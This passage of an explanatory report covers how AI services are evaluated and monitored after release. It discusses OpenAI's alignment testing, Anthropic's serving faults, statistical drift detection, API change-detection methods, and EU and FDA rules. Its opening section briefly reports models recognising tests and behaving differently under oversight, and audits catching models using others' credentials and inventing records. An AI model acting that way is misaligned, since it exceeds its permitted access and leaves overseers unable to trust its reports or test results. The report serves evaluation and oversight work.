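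The decline may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have judged that other safeguards made up for it. Since the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't name the two evaluations in which it did worse, outsiders can't compare the models on the same tests. OpenAI disclosed the decline, in keeping with its promise to explain known limitations. Given that disclosure, an administrator whose agent issues refunds should check the agent's reports against the payment records.

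thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports a more complicated pattern. Models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what researchers had expected. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. This suggests that such tests can still help to rank models, even if their failure rates don't carry over to real use.

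OpenAI's December post lists tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, which may include sycophancy, though the post doesn't mention it. The post also describes using AI auditors to find problems that aren't yet on the list. The auditors vary the tasks and surroundings to provoke misconduct, and staff turn confirmed problems into regular tests. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. This method addresses the kind of gap OpenAI had in 2025, but an auditor still needs some idea of what counts as misconduct, and flattery that pleases the user is less obvious than a forged record.

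In November, OpenAI also agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A similar review in early 2025 might have revealed that no release test covered sycophancy.

The arrangement is less suited to picking up staff doubts. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Under these limits, an outside assessor in April 2025 could have studied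 the favourable test results without hearing that some testers thought the model felt slightly off.

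## Anthropic's serving faults and how degraded answers are detected

OpenAI's flattering update was a new version of a model, so there was a release to test and an old version to return to. In August 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers because of faults in the systems that run them, although the models themselves had not changed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped for about a week. Anthropic took a month to fix the first.

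Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it directly or through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic wants the answers to be equally good on all of these, so its engineers have to check every infrastructure change on each combination of chip and platform.

### Three overlapping faults

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. On 5 August, some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made the problem much worse. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

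The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected how the software chose the next token. A language model calculates a probability for each possible token, and the software picks one at random from the more likely ones. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model gives "Paris" 97 percent, "Lyon" 2 percent and "Marseille" 1 percent. If the software drops the most likely token, it will answer "Lyon" two times out of three.

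In December 2024, Anthropic saw its TPU software drop the most probable token because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault could appear or vanish depending on which operations ran beforehand or whether debugging tools were on.

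| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August); at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI | Corrected routing |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published | Rollback, and a new test for unexpected characters |
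| Lost top token | Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published | Rollback, then an exact method |

Anthropic never reproduced the third fault on Sonnet 4 but still rolled the change back there. It accepted the slight loss of efficiency from using the exact method.

### Why the faults lasted for weeks

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. It says these evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting. If a model succeeds on 70 percent of a benchmark's 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If each task takes one request, a fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which can also hide a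 fault. A coding agent may write a bad line, see a test fail and correct it, so the task still counts as a success even though the user waited longer.

The first warning came from user reports, but these conflicted because each fault had its own symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. In a hypothetical case, each user sends 50 requests, in five conversations of ten. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted independently, about a third of users will have at least one bad request. If whole conversations are misrouted together at the same rate, only about 4 percent of users will be affected, but they will have ten bad requests in a row. Those users would say that Claude had become useless, while most others would see nothing wrong.

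The average also did not show how many people had encountered the fault. A notice quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic later calculated that about 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, its programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change looked routine and the company had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes.

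Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the exchange they needed to reproduce a fault. The rules protect users, and some checks can work within them, such as software that scans answers for unexpected Thai characters without anybody reading them.

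Anthropic notices outright failures much sooner than degraded answers. On 16 June 2026, around 10 percent of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began returning errors at 17:23 UTC, and the company posted a public notice six minutes later (Anthropic, *Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). Monitoring software can count error codes without judging any answers, but a bad answer usually comes with a success code.

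### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of its live systems, and better tools for investigating user feedback. In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again complained of worse answers, for six weeks according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). This time the causes were three changes to the product around the model, which Anthropic described on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

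On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program appear frozen for some users, and internal tests showed only slightly lower quality at medium effort. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, and users could change the setting back. Most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

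The second change, introduced on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it cleared that reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working without its reasons for earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

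On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers later removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic seems to have applied the earlier lessons to its servers but not to Claude Code, the product built on top of them. It says it could immediately confirm that the servers were unaffected, which suggests better monitoring there, though it doesn't explain how it knew. For Claude Code, evaluations again failed to reproduce what users described, and early complaints again looked like normal variation. The evaluations Anthropic ran before release didn't include one that could detect the harmful instruction. Many employees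 also used a different build from the public one, so their experience was weaker evidence about the customers' version.

Anthropic responded faster in some respects. It began investigating in early March, soon after the first change, and the harmful instruction lasted four days. It has since promised to have more staff use the public build and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the instructions. It also promised a gradual rollout and a waiting period for changes that might lower quality.

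LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of silently degrading Claude Code for seven weeks, although Anthropic did announce the first change. LeadDev is right that developers need a warning during an incident as well as an explanation afterwards. Even before a company knows the cause, it can tell customers that it is investigating complaints, so that they can check their results or postpone important work.

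### Finding a small fault in a daily average

Suppose the company with the customer-service assistant grades a random sample of 1,000 answers a day, of which 2 percent normally fail. The standard error of the daily failure rate is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points.

Suppose a fault like Anthropic's sends 0.8 percent of requests to the wrong servers, and half of those requests get bad answers. The failure rate rises from 2 percent to about 2.4 percent. At a million requests a day, that is about 4,000 more bad answers daily, but the sample will contain only about 24 failures instead of 20.

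A common alarm goes off when a daily result is more than three standard errors above normal. Here the limit is about 3.3 percent, so at least 34 failures in the sample would set it off. With the fault present, the sample has that many failures on only about 3 percent of days, so the company would wait a month on average for the alarm.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead of judging each day separately. The statistician E. S. Page published the idea in 1954. The company updates a running total every day:

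new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's failures − 22).

The 22 is halfway between the 20 failures expected on a normal day and the 24 expected with the fault. The total therefore tends to fall by two on a normal day, though never below zero, and to rise by two on a day with the fault. Four days with 25, 21, 28 and 23 failures would take the total from zero to 3, 2, 8 and 9, although none of those days would trigger the three-sigma alarm. If the chart's alarm goes off when the total reaches 23, the chart detects this fault in about 11 days on average.

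With that setting, the company can expect a false alarm roughly every 15 months, about as often as with the three-sigma rule. Lowering the alarm level to 15 would shorten detection to about a week but produce a false alarm every three months. If an alarm only starts an investigation, a false one takes a few hours of staff time, though staff may stop taking alarms seriously after too many false ones. If an alarm triggers an automatic rollback, a false one also takes a good version away from customers.

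The chart is tuned to a particular size of fault. It would take much longer to detect a rise of 0.1 points, because the total would still tend to fall. Large faults can be detected without it. If 16 percent of requests were misrouted for a whole day and half of them failed, the failure rate would be nearly 10 percent and any reasonable alarm would go off.

Splitting the results by server can work faster than either method. About eight of the 1,000 answers graded each day would come from the wrong servers. Normally, a failure would appear among those eight about once a week, but with the fault about four would fail each day. An alarm set at three failures a day would have a 77 percent chance of detecting the fault on the first day, and would give a false alarm only about once in four or five years. This requires the company to record which servers produced each answer. Each split also adds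 a chart, and 50 charts that each give a false alarm every 15 months would together give one about every nine days.

The calculations so far assume a perfect grader. If the grader catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers, the normal flag rate becomes 2.6 percent and the fault raises it by only 0.32 percentage points. A chart retuned to keep the same false alarm rate would need about 18 days to detect the fault instead of 11.

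A change in the grader can also look like a change in the assistant. If the grader starts flagging 1.4 percent of good answers instead of 1 percent, the chart will rise almost exactly as it would with the serving fault. The risk is greater when the grader is a rented model, especially one from the same supplier, because one fault could affect both. To check for this, the company can have people label a few hundred answers as good or bad, then give the grader those same answers every day.

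The chart will also rise if customers start asking harder questions, much as the sepsis model's alerts rose when the pandemic changed the mix of patients. A fixed set of test prompts avoids this problem.

### Testing a rented model from outside

A company that rents a model usually sees only its answers, so it can look for faults by sending the same test prompts every day and comparing the results. A change in wording is weak evidence of a fault, because the software picks tokens at random and the same request can give slightly different probabilities depending on what else the server is processing. The company therefore needs to collect several answers to each prompt and run a two-sample test, which checks whether the old and new answers could have come from the same distribution.

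Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for language models. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token, then calculates

difference = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

Suppose two answers from the same sample match at 12 positions on average, but an old answer and a new one match at only nine. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusual, the software shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the difference. If only 1 percent of the shuffles give 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

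With about 250 answers to 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77 percent against watermarked models and models whose numbers had been rounded to save memory, but it was much weaker against the mildest rounding. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the version Meta published.

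That price is reasonable for a single audit but adds up with frequent checks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced the cost in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) by using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to its most likely next tokens. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average log probabilities with earlier ones. It can detect a single step of further training, but it needs log probabilities, which only 23 percent of the services they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned.

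Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected model changes using only the text of the answers in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They searched for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, an unchanged model keeps switching between the two tokens. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so only one of them appears. They found such prompts for about three-quarters of the 131 services they tried.

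The table gives the cost of hourly checks for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. AUC here measures how well each method distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing. Both studies focused on small changes but used different sets of models, so methods with similar scores shouldn't be ranked.

| Method | What the customer must see | AUC | Cost per year |
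|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| A 100-question algebra test | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

A company that runs a test every hour at the usual 5 percent significance level will get about 438 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by accumulating evidence over successive checks, as a CUSUM does. Each check uses 800 short requests. The system detected a different model, a new version, different serving software and rounded numbers at the next check. A small reduction in the randomness setting took 18 checks to detect.

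These methods have found many apparent changes in commercial services. The log-probability study followed 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, none of them at the 19 OpenAI services. The study of near-tied prompts found lasting changes at eight of 53 services within 23 days, or about 2.4 per service per year. The two studies followed different services, and suppliers confirmed very few of the changes. A public notice from the hosting company Together AI confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. Another host, Parasail, told Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

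New hardware can slightly alter a model's output probabilities without making its answers worse, so a detected change should prompt the company to run its own quality tests. A test can also miss a change, since a dishonest supplier could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model.

An administrator may also suspect that a reseller never supplied the right model. The company can check this by running its own copy if the model's weights are public. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) takes one answer per prompt from the supplier and checks how it ranks among the copy's probabilities. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model output, the test typically needs 100 answers from the local copy per prompt.

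Answers from a closed model have to be compared with those from the developer's own service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, prompt a model to pick a letter, number or colour, because models differ in which ones they pick most often. With 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, their test detected most cases where a reseller had substituted another model for every request. However, hidden instructions or different settings could also trigger an alarm when the reseller was serving the right model.

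A fault that affects only a small share of requests is much harder to find this way. A fault affecting a share π of requests shifts the overall distribution only π times as far as a complete substitution would, so a test needs about 1/π² times as many requests. If 250 requests are enough to detect a complete substitution, detecting a fault in 16 percent of requests takes about 10,000, and detecting one in 0.8 percent takes nearly 4 million. Sticky routing makes detection harder still, because all of a customer's test requests may reach healthy servers. Outside testing could therefore have detected Anthropic's misrouting at its worst, but probably not during most of August.

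Looking for outputs that a model never produces when it is working properly takes less work. If a fault puts a Thai character in one English answer out of 10,000, a sample of 30,000 answers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one with the error. The assistant produces that many in about 45 minutes, and ordinary software can scan all of them.

### Version pinning and release records

A customer can avoid some changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a model by a dated name that the supplier promises not to reuse. Many customers instead use an alias, a general name that points to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin, and only two published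 a list of the version each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model.

Pinning a version keeps the model the same, but the supplier can still change its safety filters, routing or hardware without changing the version name. None of the nine developers disclosed the route in its responses. Pinning Sonnet 4 in August 2025 would not have protected a customer from Anthropic's routing fault. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six developers' terms restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage outside testing, so the company should make sure its contract allows the tests it plans to run.

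A pinned version also lasts only as long as the supplier keeps running it. When the supplier retires it, the customer can no longer roll back to it and must move to another model by the supplier's deadline, even if the replacement hasn't passed the customer's tests. Together AI's redirect shows that an old name can also keep working while a different model answers, which is worse because no error message tells customers that something has changed. The contract should rule out redirects without consent and require enough notice of retirement for replay, grading and a canary release. The customer can also keep a second model tested and ready.

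For its own part, the company needs a dated record of every component of the served system.

| Component | What to record | A change that could affect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version requested, and any version named in the response | The host redirects an old name |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, randomness and length limits | The supplier lowers a default |
| Instructions | Full text and version | Someone adds a word limit |
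| Application | Build number, including how it handles past messages | A bug deletes earlier reasoning |
| Tools and data | Versions and dates | Staff edit the refund terms |
| Service | Supplier, region and any routing details | Requests reach the wrong servers |
| Grader | Model, instructions and results on the known answers | It flags more good answers |

The company should set important options explicitly instead of relying on the supplier's defaults, and attach the record's version number to every logged answer. Where the supplier reveals nothing about a component, a daily fingerprint of the model's answers can at least show roughly when something changed. If complaints double on a Friday, staff can then start by checking everything that changed since Thursday, including a load-balancing change that looked routine.

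## What EU and US rules require before and after deployment

A company that keeps a dated record of its served system usually does so by choice, but European and American rules require such records for some systems, along with tests before release and monitoring afterwards. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s rules for medical devices are narrower but include a more precise method for approving changes.

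### Which systems the AI Act covers, and when

The Act's duties on evidence and monitoring apply to high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help the police. The rest are regulated products, such as many medical devices, or safety components of regulated products. A refund assistant would normally fall outside both groups, though its administrator could use the Act as a checklist. Driverless taxis are mostly outside too, because the EU plans to write similar requirements into its vehicle laws.

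The general start date for these duties was August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The duties to monitor systems after sale and report incidents apply only to high-risk systems. These duties are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

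The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without such standards, each supplier has to decide for itself what the Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" means. Existing international standards don't fully solve this problem, since a study cited by Rao and colleagues found that the ISO standards it assessed define AI systems differently from the Act.

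Older systems get a further exemption. If a supplier first lawfully sells a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A competitor that launches in January 2028 has to comply from the start. The exemption spares suppliers from reassessing every old product, but it also gives them a reason to postpone improvements, since a significant redesign makes all the requirements apply at once. Buyers should therefore ask when the supplier first sold the system and whether it has changed since.

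National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a broad pause. A company that wants a full year of monitoring data by December 2027 has to start collecting it by December 2026.

### What suppliers and users must do

Article 9 requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life. Before release, the supplier must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the supplier must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

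The administrator usually works for the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. Its main duties are in Article 26:

- follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- check that the input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system and pass relevant information to the supplier
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
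- suspend use, and tell the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions.

Six months of logs are enough to investigate a recent fault but not to compare this year's graduate recruitment with last year's. The duty to suspend use is the strongest trigger in the Act, but the Act doesn't define how much evidence counts as a reason to suspend, so the administrator should decide this before launch.

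Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, following a written plan. The EU had intended to impose a binding template for these plans, but dropped it in 2026 to let suppliers fit monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A supplier of stand-alone systems that waits for the template will have three months to use it. Flexibility suits such different products, but buyers will find it harder to compare plans without a common format.

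Under Article 73, the supplier must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The supplier usually has 15 days to report after it or the user becomes aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread or disruptive cases.

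This works best when someone can see the harm and connect it to the system. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment tool may never learn why, and discrimination may show up only in statistics on thousands of applicants. Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues say that incident databases can also miss harms that nobody can observe in an individual case.

The Omnibus makes it easier to look for this kind of harm by letting companies that use high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They can't share the sensitive data with anyone else and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These limits protect the people concerned but complicate monitoring, because a company that wants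 to check a year later whether the bias has returned may have to collect the data again. The permission doesn't oblige companies to look for bias.

### Why the law sets no failure rate

The EU AI Act sets no maximum failure rate for any system. The supplier chooses the thresholds and must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable.

There are good reasons not to set a single legal minimum for accuracy. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool that sorts job applications would be unacceptable in a device that controls a ventilator. Measured accuracy can also change with the definition of the event, as it did with Epic's sepsis model, so a supplier could meet the minimum by choosing a convenient definition. Participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are under pressure to meet it.

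But without a required number, a supplier can make a weak system look accurate. Suppose a supplier declares that its recruitment tool is 95 percent accurate. If only 5 percent of applicants are suitable, a program that rejects everybody would be just as accurate. The declaration also means little without the sample size. If the supplier tested 200 applications, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 91 to 98 percent, while testing 20,000 would narrow the range to between 94.7 and 95.3 percent.

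The law could require better declarations without setting one failure-rate limit for every system. A supplier could state how it defines a failure, how many cases it tested, where the cases came from, how many failed, and an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. Regulators or standards bodies could then set limits for narrow uses where people agree on what counts as a failure. Under the current wording, an administrator has to ask for most of these details.

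### Approval in advance for changes to medical devices

In the United States, a medical device maker generally needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains an AI model every year could therefore face a new review every year. Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews the planned changes together with the device, and the maker can later carry them out without another application if it follows the plan.

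FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The 2025 edition keeps this structure. The table shows how a maker might plan one yearly update to a hypothetical sepsis device that now catches 80 percent of cases.

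| Part of the plan | What the maker writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model once a year on new patients, with the same inputs, to reduce false alarms. Every hospital gets the same version, and staff install it. |
| Modification protocol | Test on 500 sepsis cases and 6,500 other patients from five hospitals that supplied no training data. False alarms must fall by at least a fifth. The lower end of the 95 percent interval for cases caught must be at least 78 percent, and the model must catch at least 70 percent at each hospital. |
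| Impact assessment | Nurses get fewer needless alerts, but the new model may miss patients whom the old one caught. The limit for each hospital and continued monitoring reduce that risk. |

On these patients, the old version catches 400 sepsis cases and raises 1,200 false alarms. The new one catches 412 and raises 888. False alarms fall by 26 percent, and the interval for the share of cases caught starts at about 79 percent, so the update meets both overall criteria. But it fails because it catches only 65 of 100 cases at one hospital.

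Under FDA's guidance, the maker then looks for the cause. If the hospital sent laboratory results with the wrong times, the failure is unrelated to the planned change, and the maker may test again. If the model itself is worse for that hospital's patients, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the update, even though it is better on average. If the approved plan allowed for local versions, the maker could release the update at just the other four hospitals.

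The limits need care because one set too high would often reject a good update. A version that really catches 80 percent of cases at every hospital has about a 3 percent chance of catching fewer than 70 out of 100 at one or more of the five hospitals. With a limit of 75, it would fail about 37 percent of the time. The plan's main strength is that the maker has to choose the limits before it sees the results. OpenAI had no comparable rule in April 2025, when it had to weigh its testers' unease against good test results at the last moment.

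FDA also expects makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparison with the original can reveal a decline that is small at each update but adds up. For example, a device that first caught 80 percent of cases would catch only 75 percent after five updates that each lowered the rate by one percentage point.

The guidance isn't binding, but an approved plan has legal force. If a maker deviates from the plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seek an injunction or seize the device. A new use for the device normally falls outside the plan. FDA recommends including only a few specific changes, which suits a device retrained yearly better than one built on a supplier's language model, because the maker can't describe in advance a change that the supplier hasn't announced.

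The EU AI Act has a similar provision. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first conformity assessment don't require a new assessment. The Act gives much less detail than the FDA does about how to test those changes.

FDA reports strong interest in change control plans, but that interest doesn't show how many devices have a plan or how often makers have used one. Monitoring in real use is less settled than testing before an update. FDA expects makers to track safety and performance as they introduce changes, but leaves them to specify much of the method in their plans. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request could lead to better guidance, but it puts no new duty on makers.

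### What NIST found missing

Many of the methods these rules depend on have no agreed form yet. The six kinds of monitoring that Rao and colleagues distinguish can at least help an administrator see what a monitoring plan leaves out. For example, a hospital that tracks only a sepsis model's accuracy would miss a human-factors problem such as nurses starting to ignore the alerts.

Participants in the NIST workshops said that monitoring teams often lack a performance baseline and a threshold for acting when results depart from it. They also lack correct answers to compare outputs with, because these can arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Some didn't know what to do after detecting an anomaly, or who was responsible for fixing it. A legal duty to monitor doesn't solve these problems. The supplier in the sepsis example could solve them because it had defined the disease, collected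 known cases and set limits before the test.

Information is also split between companies. A model's developer may not know how customers use it, and customers can't inspect its internal workings. Logs could help both, but they may contain personal data that the customer can't legally share. The parts of a large system also often keep separate logs that are hard to combine. When employees use AI through personal accounts, their employer has no logs of that use.

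The NIST report compiles expert opinions and published research, so it doesn't measure how common these problems are. It also gives no tested procedure for solving them. But most of the problems match cases in this field. For example, Anthropic couldn't easily connect complaints with recent changes to its servers, even though it ran the whole service itself.

### Documents, rights and triggers

The three instruments give an administrator quite different things.

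| Instrument | Documents | Information about the system | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Instructions for use, and the organisation's own logs | Declared accuracy and known limitations | Suspend use when there is reason to suspect a risk; report serious incidents |
| FDA change plan | Labelling and a public summary | What changed, how the new version performs and how users will be told | The maker can't release an update that fails the agreed tests |
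| NIST report | A list of monitoring categories and known gaps | None about a particular system | None |

The AI Act gives the administrator the clearest personal responsibility. But it doesn't entitle customers to the supplier's monitoring plan, which is part of the technical file that authorities can inspect. The supplier must tell customers when it corrects or withdraws a system that breaks the rules, but it doesn't have to tell them about every incident elsewhere. A buyer should use the contract to require access to the plan and notice of such incidents.

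The FDA's method produces better evidence about a change, but it mainly regulates the manufacturer. A hospital still has to test each new version on its own patients, so its contract should allow time for this testing before the update goes live.

### Paperwork or evidence

Critics of such rules argue that they produce documents without showing whether a system works. This criticism has some support among the people who do the monitoring. One participant in NIST's workshops asked why anyone should trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. Compliance can also delay the evidence it is supposed to secure. Another participant said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

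A supplier could also satisfy much of the AI Act by describing its procedures well. But a risk register with 200 entries doesn't show how often a recruitment tool rejects suitable people. A two-page record of 3,000 tests would be more useful to the administrator if it included the failures and where the test cases came from.

Calculating a failure rate requires records of failures. Outside researchers could study Waymo's crashes because a federal order made companies report them. Companies have reasons not to disclose failures, and participants in the NIST workshops complained that there was little incentive to report incidents. The AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months is an improvement where a company would otherwise delete them after a month.

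The reply to the critics is therefore right that duties are needed, but how useful the records are depends on what the law requires companies to record. Waymo's crash reports could be used for a comparison with human drivers only because the company also published its mileage. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but doesn't require suppliers to publish how often their systems run. Suppose one recruitment tool has 12 reported incidents in ten million applications, or 1.2 per million, and another has three in one million. A buyer who sees only the incident reports would choose the second tool, even though its incident rate is higher.
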